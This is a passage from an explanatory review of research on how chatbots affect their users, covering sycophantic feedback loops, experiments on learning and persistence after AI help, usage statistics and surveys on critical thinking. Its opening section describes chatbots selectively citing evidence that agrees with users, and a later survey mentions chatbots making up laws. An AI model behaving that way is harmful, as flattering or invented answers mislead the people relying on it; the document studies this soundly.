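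This is probably because even a slanted answer contains some information the user lacked. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate. This is the best evidence on ordinary short conversations, because it includes people who did not talk to a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about weeks of conversation on a subject that matters to the user personally.

### What decides which way a loop runs

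How the model selects evidence in each reply seems to matter most. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of arguments supporting the user's view predicted the effect on decisions better than general agreement or flattery. A model can therefore correct its user while staying polite, and it can mislead in a neutral tone if it mentions only supporting facts.

The effect also depends on how much weight users give the replies. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to sycophancy discount it, and weekly users of AI moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users. In the formal model, distrust mostly kept informed users of a very sycophantic chatbot from adopting the false belief, but it also kept them from learning the truth.

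Information from outside the conversation can also change the direction. Suppose the user in Chandra and colleagues' model consults an impartial source, as informative as the chatbot's evidence, once for every reply. At π = 0.8, only 40% of all the reports the user receives are then sycophantic, and the tipping point rises from 52.5% to 65%. With four such checks for every reply, the tipping point disappears. A programmer who runs the code after each suggestion gets such checks automatically, but someone discussing a grievance or a private theory has to look for them.

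Developers can make a model less sycophantic through the standing instructions they give it. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophancy fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. The models also became colder. In a separate set of conversations about users' feelings, Gemini ignored, distorted or dismissed what the user had shared 42% of the time, up from 5%. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that prompt to fit their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

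## Experiments that take the model away

If a language model changed its users as little as an amplifier changes a microphone, people who had worked with one would later do as well alone as people who had worked without one. Researchers test this by having people practise a task with or without a model and then testing everyone without it. In several of these experiments, people who practised with a model did worse on the test, but in others they did as well or better.

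### Three ways to do worse

People who practise with a model may do worse once it is taken away because they missed some practice and so learned less than they would have alone. They may have become less persistent and give up on problems they could still solve. Or they may have lost a skill they used to have.

Suppose everyone scores 60 on a test before practising. On a later test without the model, people who practised alone score 75 and people who practised with the model score 65. The model users are 10 marks behind, but they have improved by 5, so they have missed practice rather than lost a skill. If they had fallen to 55, missed practice could not be the whole explanation. A researcher needs the earlier test to tell these cases apart, and needs the group that practised alone because fatigue, boredom or harder questions can lower anyone's score. A fall from 95 with the model to 65 without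 it does not show a loss of skill, since the model may just have been helping.

Scores alone also don't measure persistence, because a skipped question and a wrong answer both count as zero. To measure persistence, a researcher has to record how often people give up.

### Fractions and reading comprehension

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and building up to problems with three steps. Part of the group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip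 any problem, and those who answered wrongly saw the correct solution. Pay did not depend on the answers.

The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

These figures may exaggerate the effect because of whom Liu and colleagues excluded. They removed people who failed an attention check and anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who could not do fractions would usually miss that three-problem minimum on their own but could reach it with the model's help. As a result, they removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone they removed would have solved none of the final problems, the AI group would have solved about 55% and the control group about 54%. That assumption is extreme, but because it could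 be true, this experiment cannot establish the effect by itself.

The second experiment fixed the problem. All 667 participants first tried three easy fraction problems alone. Liu and colleagues then removed those who solved none of them or failed the attention check, which was 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, and lost it when the AI group lost the model. On the final problems, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%. The gap was statistically significant but only about a third as large as in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group solved 78% and the control group 85%, so the gap did not depend on including people who were weak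 at fractions.

In the third experiment, 201 people read pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice questions about how one author would respond to the other. The AI group could use GPT-5 for the first five questions but not for the last three. After similar exclusions, the AI group answered 76% of the last three correctly and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%. Answers that took less than five seconds counted as skipped.

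Some of each gap came from people giving up, since a skipped problem counted as unsolved. The AI group's skip rate was higher than the control group's by 9 percentage points in the first experiment, 3 in the second and 7 in the third. Even if people would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers, which could be due to missed practice or less careful work.

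Missed practice is a plausible explanation for the fractions results, because one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to an earlier one that the control group had to work out. It is less plausible for the reading results, where lower effort seems a better explanation, because five short passages are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either idea. The second experiment was also slightly unbalanced, because its instructions encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, and people might give up less readily on work that mattered to them. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people were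 much more careful when they had money and feedback to motivate them.

### Taking answers or taking hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the model. The table compares their results. The scores on the easy problems are approximate.

| Use of the model | Share of AI group | Easy problems solved beforehand | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
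|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 76% | 77% | 7% |

People who used the model for hints did about as well as the control group, and those who used it for answers did much worse. But people chose for themselves how to use the model, so this difference doesn't show that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. Someone who wanted to finish quickly might both ask for answers and put little effort into the final problems.

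Liu and colleagues point out that the groups did not differ significantly on the easy problems, which suggests that they started with similar skill. But the people who did not use the model solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Both groups had practised without AI, so the model can hardly have caused that difference. The most likely explanation is that people who turn down help are more determined or more able in ways that three easy problems don't measure. Similar differences could explain the 11-point gap between people who took hints and people who took answers. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get hints or answers.

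### A plain tutor and a guarded one

An earlier experiment in a Turkish high school did assign different kinds of help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand students in four 90-minute mathematics lessons. In each lesson, a teacher explained the topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

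During practice, the control group had the textbook and their notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give step-by-step hints instead of answers. The instructions were written with teachers and included the correct solutions.

GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. This is a relative figure, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group, so despite their much higher practice grades, they had not learned detectably more than students who practised with the textbook.

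The guarded tutor, GPT Tutor, differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the right solutions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT Base gave a correct answer only 51% of the time, and that most of its users asked for the answer and copied it. Some of the harm may therefore have come from studying wrong solutions, which would be less of a problem with today's models. Wrong solutions probably don't explain all of the harm, because the model in Liu and colleagues' experiments had the correct solutions, and people who used it still did worse afterwards.

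Students with GPT Base mistakenly thought they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor mistakenly thought they had done better than the control group. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. A student who judges by how well practice went will therefore have little reason to change how they use the model.

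### Learning a programming library

Adults learning on the job can miss practice too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. All could search the web, and half also had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

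The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks in time, while four people in the control group did not.

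The largest gap was in questions about finding bugs. The control group had encountered a median of three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, and the control group's errors more often involved the ideas that make Trio different from ordinary Python. Shen and Tamkin think much of the control group's learning came from fixing these errors. The AI group plausibly learned less because it missed this practice, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors to test that. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the gap can't be a loss of existing skill.

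Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as the control group. The four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. The four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their bugs did worst, at 24%, and were the slowest. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the patterns have the same weakness as the split between hints and answers.

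Participants in these experiments may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In the pilot studies, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway on the first recruitment platform, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings, so Shen and Tamkin moved to a platform that allowed screen recording. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI after the sidebar was gone and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use, but some people in either group may still have cheated.

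### Essays and brain recordings

The best-known study of this subject is one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each participant wrote three essays over four months while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). According to The Decoder, most participants were students from five universities around Boston, and they had 20 minutes for each essay.

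The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their connectivity in two frequency bands was lower than Kosmyna and colleagues would expect from engaged writers. The researchers call the longer-term harm of relying on the tool "cognitive debt".

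Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise several objections to the study by Kosmyna and colleagues. They calculate that such a study needs about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Although that is a demanding standard, the fourth session, the only one without the model, had just 18 people across both conditions. Kosmyna and colleagues allowed for up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for false positives. They also contradict themselves about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

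There are two further objections to the claim of lasting harm. In the fourth session, people wrote on topics they had written about before, and no group repeated a topic without changing tools, so familiarity could explain some of the difference. Weaker connectivity can also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than worse thinking.

People unsurprisingly have trouble quoting sentences they did not write. Participants who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those with no tools, so relying on an outside source did not by itself affect their memory. The study is some evidence that people engage less with an essay when a chatbot helps to write it, but hardly any evidence that they write or reason worse afterwards.

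### Four weeks of judging news

In June 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publicised a study of people who used a chatbot to check the news. In *Your brain on AI*, an article for the institute's Media Lab, Conner-Simons writes that by week four participants were 15% worse at identifying fake news without AI "than they were before". The underlying paper, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), reports that number, but as a measure of something else.

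Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who completed all three sessions, two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks. In each session, people first judged alone whether four pictures with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. The researchers had removed items that the chatbot misjudged in testing. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points during the conversations.

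The reported fall of 15.3 points is the change in unaided accuracy from the end of the first session to the end of the last, both measured just after people had used the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, two weeks after their previous conversation, is a better measure of lasting change. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

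The larger fall was almost entirely in recognising fake items. Accuracy on real items hardly changed, whereas it would have risen if people had simply been calling more items real. But the study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. Such a group might also have tired of the exercise by the third session and looked less closely at the last few pictures. The study still gives fair evidence that 12 conversations with a persuasive chatbot did not make people noticeably better at spotting fakes, although about a quarter of the participants became more confident over the month that the chatbot had taught them how.

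### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Some experiments have found that people return to their ordinary level once the model is gone. Shen and Tamkin mention one by Wu and colleagues where AI improved short pieces of writing, such as performance reviews, but the gain did not carry over to the next task. In another, by Wiles and colleagues, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not afterwards, and the researchers compared the model to an "exoskeleton". This is close to what the amplifier comparison predicts for unaided performance. In the Argentine experiment on education, Cruces and colleagues also found no loss after the model was taken away.

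Other studies have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students studied with or without AI and then took a test on which AI was forbidden. Studying without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. Some of the advantage remained a week later. Students who had studied with AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, which may account for a little of their early advantage. Unlike the Turkish students, those who had used AI did not think they knew more than the others.

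The reported benefit was far larger for medical undergraduates. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* found that students who studied with AI remembered more than those who studied in the usual way, by 1.39 standard deviations after a week and 1.01 after a month. The paper suggests that some of this benefit may have come from students paying more attention because the format was new to them. It also describes large differences between students who actively questioned the model and those who copied from it.

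Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, can help settle such disagreements only if the studies measure the same thing. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises one that combined 69 studies and found an average benefit of 0.7 standard deviations for students' academic performance, arguing that better work done with a model is not evidence of learning. In one study of students who gave feedback on each other's work, the improvement shrank when the assistance ended.

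*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers programming only. Across ten studies, the average effect of AI on learning was 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with a small harm, no effect or a fair-sized benefit. Results varied widely between studies, and an important reason was whether students still had the model during the test. The average is therefore not a clean estimate of how students perform without it.

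### What each design can detect

The five main studies differ in when they tested people without the model and in which of the three effects they could have found.

| Study | Last test without the model | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Minutes later | Missed practice and lower persistence, partly separated by the skip rate |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same lesson | Missed practice, possibly mixed with lower effort |
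| Shen and Tamkin | Right after the tasks | Missed practice |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Fourth session, with 18 people | Brain activity and memory of the essay, but none of the three clearly |
| Rani and colleagues | Two weeks after the last use | Change over a month, but not its cause |

None of these experiments can properly detect the loss of an existing skill. Doing so would require testing skilled people without a model before and after months of ordinary use, and comparing them with a similar group who kept working without one. The closest evidence comes from an observational study in which endoscopists working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their clinics introduced it than before.

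Missed practice and lower persistence are easier to separate. Researchers could pay people for correct answers on the final test, which should restore their effort but not the knowledge they failed to gain. They could also have people use a model for an unrelated task before the fractions test. These people would have missed no practice at fractions, so if they still gave up sooner, the cause would have to be lower persistence.

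It is also unclear how long any of the harm lasts. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether their effect would last a few hours. They cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI later remembered less than others. That finding conflicts with the result for medical students. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which compares several of these studies, concludes that none of them can replace a delayed test of how well people check claims by themselves.

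*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has the longest follow-up, covering millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It links AI to students spending less time on mathematics problems and learning less from them. Nobody assigned students to use AI or not, so the study compares problems that AI can easily solve with those it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

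### Help that preserved learning

The best evidence in favour of hints comes from experiments that assigned them. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm that GPT Base caused. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Their gains were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who got help written by human tutors. However, the group without help had nothing to consult, whereas the Turkish control group had a textbook and notes, so the gain over no help was easier to achieve than it looks.

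The observational evidence is mostly consistent with this. People who asked for hints about fractions or explanations of Trio did better than those who asked for finished answers. In Rani and colleagues' study, people judged new fake items somewhat better after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions. But the researchers examined 21 kinds of conversational move, so a few would probably correlate with accuracy by chance. Guiding questions were also linked more strongly to how well people did before the conversation than after it, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good judges.

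Hints may also lower accuracy while the chatbot is present. Conversations with more guiding questions had slightly lower accuracy, though that link could be due to chance. Hints did not have this effect in the Turkish school, where students with GPT Tutor did far better during practice than those with GPT Base, perhaps because GPT Tutor had the right solutions.

A larger difficulty is that many people prefer answers. When Liu and colleagues let people choose, more than twice as many took answers as took hints, and most of the Turkish students with GPT Base also took answers. Programmers were more curious, and 21 of the 25 whose recordings were available asked for at least one explanation. GPT Tutor worked in a classroom where students had only the program the researchers gave them. At home, a student who gets a hint and wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

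## Usage records, surveys and interviews

Most of the experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks and used tasks the researchers chose. Usage records and surveys cover what people do with AI in ordinary life, sometimes on a larger scale than any experiment could. But researchers didn't assign these people to use AI or to use it in a particular way, so heavy and light users may have differed before they started using it.

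### Schooling levels in prompts and answers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the figure that seems to support the amplifier comparison most directly. For a January report on how people use AI, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from one week in November 2025. It had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompts and, separately, the answers, then averaged each estimate by country and by US state. The two averages had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states (including Washington, DC, but not Wyoming). A correlation of 1 would mean that all the places fell exactly on a straight line.

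Anthropic takes this to mean that Claude can give highly sophisticated answers but tends to do so only when the prompt is also sophisticated. It adds that countries with more education may therefore be better placed to benefit from AI even if everyone adopts it equally, which would be amplification on a national scale.

However, a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, while the gain is the slope of that line. If every extra year of schooling in a country's prompts went with exactly an extra fifth of a year in its answers, the correlation would be 1 but the gain would be only 0.2.

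### What averaging does to a correlation

The correlation is also so high partly because it compares averages. Suppose that some shared factor, such as the mix of jobs in a country, raises or lowers the level of prompts and answers together. It varies between countries with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Within each country, prompts vary around the national level with a variance of 9, and answers do the same, independently of the prompts. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance. For single conversations it is

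1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

Averaging 1,000 conversations from each country leaves the shared part alone but divides the independent part by 1,000, because the ups and downs mostly cancel. The correlation between national averages is then

1 / (1 + 9/1,000) ≈ 0.99

Even with 200 conversations per country, the fewest Anthropic accepted in its charts of countries, it would be about 0.96.

Within each country in this example, users who write more sophisticated prompts don't tend to get more sophisticated answers, yet the national averages for prompts and answers match almost perfectly. The variances are invented, and in real conversations a technical prompt probably tends to get a technical answer. But we can't infer how strong that tendency is for individual users from a correlation of 0.925 between countries.

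### Topic, ratings and quality

The topic of the request is a likely candidate for the shared factor. Anthropic compared requests for help with software to those about managing everyday life. Both the prompts and the answers about software took about 13.8 years of schooling to understand, while those about everyday life took between 9.1 and 9.4. A question about a database, for example, contains technical words, and any useful answer will contain them too.

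Suppose half of the conversations in one country and a fifth in another are about software, and the rest are about everyday life. With Anthropic's figures, the average level of both prompts and answers would be about 11.5 years in the first country and 10.2 in the second. This gap of more than a year would appear even if programmers in the two countries wrote identical questions. To separate the effect of prompting from that of topic, a researcher would have to compare people who ask for the same thing in different ways, as controlled tests of prompt wording do.

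The same model also rated both sides of each conversation. If a technical prompt makes Claude rate the answer as harder to read, or if Claude underestimates the difficulty of text in some languages, the error shifts both estimates the same way and raises the correlation. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations. It also found that prompts related to an occupation were rated as needing more schooling when more of that occupation's workers had degrees. Anthropic considers the ratings right in direction but not exact. That is good enough for ranking topics by difficulty, but it doesn't rule out an error common to both sides.

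Most importantly, a more complex answer isn't always a better one. Someone who asks about a rash in plain words is usually better off with an answer in plain words. Anthropic also had Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded. Across countries, success fell as the schooling level of prompts rose, contrary to what the amplifier comparison would suggest. Across US states it rose, but the relationship was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for income, type of use and several other factors. The success rate was 78% for everyday life and 61% for software.

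Anthropic's explanation for the negative relationship across countries is that more educated populations may attempt harder tasks. This is plausible, so the relationship is not evidence that good prompts do harm. For the same reason, a national average is a poor measure of what better prompting does for a given task.

One result in the same data fits the comparison better. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person alone and how long it took with Claude's help. Tasks whose prompts needed a high-school education went about 9 times faster with help, and those that needed a college degree about 12 times faster. At those rates, a one-hour job would take about seven minutes and five minutes respectively. The more demanding tasks failed slightly more often, but their speedup was still larger after Anthropic adjusted for that. If the pattern also holds between people, AI would save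 more time for those with more education. But this result too compares tasks rather than people, and both times are Claude's own estimates.

### Experienced users

Anthropic's next report (2026) comes closer to comparing people on the same task. It split another million conversations, from one week in February 2026, by how long ago the user had signed up. Conversations with users who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, again as judged by Claude.

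Experienced users might do better because they bring easier work. To test this, Anthropic compared long-standing and newer users within narrow categories of request, such as corporate financial analysis. The experienced users' advantage shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when the analysis also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. Avoiding difficult topics can't explain the advantage, because experienced users wrote prompts at a higher level, by almost a year of schooling for every year since they joined.

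One reading is that people learn to use a model by using it. This would fit Anand and Idan's finding that students skilled with AI gained more from it, and it would mean that users' skill affects what they get. The effect would be modest, though, since an advantage of 3 to 5 points is much smaller than the 17-point gap between software and everyday life in the earlier data.

Experienced users could also have a higher success rate without anyone having learned anything, because people who get poor results tend to leave and the data contain only those who stayed. Suppose that half of all newcomers succeed in 55% of their conversations and the other half in 75%, so that newcomers average 65%. If half of the less successful group leave within six months and everyone else stays, the remaining users average 68.3%, even though no one has improved. That increase of 3.3 points is about the size of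 the difference Anthropic found within the same task. Comparing people within the same task doesn't remove this problem, since the less successful users may have been worse at every task.

Early users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic notes that they are more likely to be technical, and that a wave of sign-ups around February brought in more casual users. It acknowledges both problems and expects to separate them from learning as it collects more data. The direct way to do so is to follow the same people from their first week, including those who later leave, and see whether their success rates rise.

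The records also contain weak evidence that feedback helps. Long-standing users more often worked on a task with Claude over several turns instead of handing it over with a single instruction. In the January report, Claude judged 67% of conversations on the Claude website successful, compared with 49% of requests from other companies' software, which Anthropic could analyse only as single exchanges. Success on the website also fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Anthropic suggests that people break long tasks into steps and correct the model as they go, which would be the subtracting kind of feedback. But people and companies send different tasks, so the difference may have little to do with correction.

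### Endoscopists before and after AI

None of these records shows how people perform after they lose access to the model. The best-known workplace data on that question come from hospitals and concern image recognition rather than a language model. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

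*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the tool. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. This fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its size is uncertain.

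Unlike the students in the Turkish experiment, these doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so missed practice while learning the task can't explain the result. They may have lost some skill, or they may have come to expect the tool's markings and looked less carefully without them. A change in attention is at least as plausible, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. It also seems easier to reverse.

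Omer Ahmad, an endoscopist who wrote a commentary published with the study, described it as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested workload as another explanation. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may find less. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison group of clinics that stayed without AI over the same months. Allocating examinations by date makes those with and without the tool comparable within the second period, but it doesn't account for other differences between the two periods.

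The study is still the most direct evidence that experienced professionals may do worse without an AI tool after getting used to it. The randomised experiments on language models did not test this. It is unknown how far the Polish result applies to writing or analysis, since those tasks don't consist of watching a screen for something a tool would otherwise point out.

### What workers report about their own thinking

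Researchers can ask people directly whether AI has changed how they think. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three times they had used it for work and said whether they had thought critically about the task. They reported critical thinking in 555 (59%) of the 936 examples that remained after the researchers discarded vague or repeated answers.

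Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that AI could do the task. Each extra point was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, which is equivalent to a drop from a 60% chance to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in judging the AI's output with about 36% higher odds. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included confidence about the particular task.

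Most participants also said that AI made thinking less of an effort. They reported less effort in understanding and organising information in 79% of the relevant examples, and in evaluating it in 55%. Some also described new work. A lawyer had to check laws that the chatbot might have made up. One user trying to study a subject with Microsoft's Copilot gave a fair description of feedback, saying they had to keep it on track because "inconsistencies evolve and amplify" as the conversation goes on.

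In their comments, participants gave ordinary reasons for not thinking hard. A sales representative with a daily quota had no time to ponder the results. Another participant had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and didn't think to check it, because the task was simple and ChatGPT could obviously do it. Not checking may have been the right decision. Lee and colleagues did not record whether the AI's output was correct, so readers can't tell from their data whether participants relied on it too much or delegated sensibly.

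Checking could also lower confidence, rather than confidence reducing checking, and the survey would show the same negative relationship. People who check an answer and find a mistake lose confidence in the AI for that kind of task, while people who never check have no reason to. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation.

The researchers also report that some participants confused using less effort with thinking less critically, particularly when they were happy with the result. The sample was young, with 72% under 35, and included only regular users. Most importantly, participants took no test and only described how they remembered handling particular tasks. Without an earlier measurement for comparison, the survey could not show a decline.

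Press coverage reported this as a loss of ability. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025), an article on the website Futurism, quotes a passage about minds left "atrophied and unprepared". The passage comes from the introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper, where they summarise Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about factory automation. This worry motivated the survey and was not one of its findings.

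### AI use and critical thinking scores

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking than less frequent users. Frequent users also did more cognitive offloading, which statistically accounted for much of the relationship between AI use and critical thinking. Younger people depended more on AI and scored lower, while more educated people scored higher regardless of how much they used it. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), the critical thinking measures included performance tasks as well as self-ratings, which makes them stronger than self-ratings alone.

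Gerlich argues that AI use leads to offloading, which weakens critical thinking. In statistical terms, offloading is the mediator. But a survey taken at one time can't show the direction of cause and effect. Suppose the correlation between AI use and offloading is 0.7, and that between offloading and critical thinking is −0.7. If the three form a simple chain, the correlation between AI use and critical thinking is the product, −0.49. The reversed chain, in which people who find analysis difficult offload more and therefore use AI more, predicts the same three numbers, so these correlations can't be used to tell the two apart.

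Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another in the original article. In the new table, which analyses how much "deep thinking" participants reported, education accounts for about 86% of the variation between them and age for about 7%. Survey answers rarely depend so heavily on one background fact. If the education figure is right, even a small difference in education between heavy and light AI users could produce a large difference in reported thinking, whatever effect AI has. Gerlich states that the correction does not affect the conclusions.

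The study also uses the term "AI tools" broadly, to include virtual assistants and recommendation systems, so its result is not specifically about language models. Someone who lets a streaming service choose the next film is offloading a decision, but is not using a chatbot's answer to build an argument.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities in spring 2025 about language models in particular. Students rated how much they trusted and used AI in their coursework, and how far they agreed with statements about reflecting on their own understanding, questioning claims and wanting to know why something works. A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on questioning claims and 0.21 lower on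 wanting to know why. Students who trusted AI more also used it more.

These are strong relationships for a survey, especially the first. But students rated both their AI use and their habits in the same ten minutes, and those who see themselves as taking shortcuts may answer both sets of questions accordingly. The researchers ran standard checks for this bias and found no sign of a serious problem, though such checks can't show whether students who say they reflect a lot actually do.

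Reverse causation is also plausible. A student with little interest in why a method works may ask a chatbot for the answer, just as they might have copied from a friend before chatbots were available. Choudhuri and colleagues propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens habits of thought and weaker habits then lead to more use. Their survey can't establish influence in either direction, which they accept by describing the results as associations.

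They also report that students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers were especially prone to disengage. The analysis shows that these students used AI more, and that people who used it more reported less engagement. It did not test whether the same amount of use went with a larger drop for these students. Some of the printed numbers are also hard to reconcile. The link from computer confidence to reflection through AI use should be the product of two links, about −0.09 at most, but the paper gives −0.17. For the need to understand, the coefficient of −0.21 lies outside its own confidence interval, which runs from 0.09 to 0.34. Missing minus signs would explain the second problem but not the first.

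Neither the students' year of study nor their experience with AI changed the pattern. This fits poorly with the idea that people learn to use a model well over time, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that longer-standing users got more successful answers. That finding concerns how well the user and model perform together, while the students described their own habits of thought. Someone could easily become better at getting answers while becoming less curious about them.

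Testing people's reasoning improves on asking them to assess it. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people individually, mostly students, about their use of AI and gave them seven short reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. Participants answered 68% correctly on average. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with difficult problems tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.36. With only 22 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship. People who have always found such problems frustrating might also blame AI for their impatience.

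Interviews are better at showing how people explain their habits. Gerlich interviewed 50 people alongside the survey, and another project interviewed 45 young people who use AI daily. People may be able to describe when they use a chatbot and how it feels to work without one. But they can't observe how well they would reason today if they had never used one, so even a sincere report that their thinking has become worse is weak evidence that it has.

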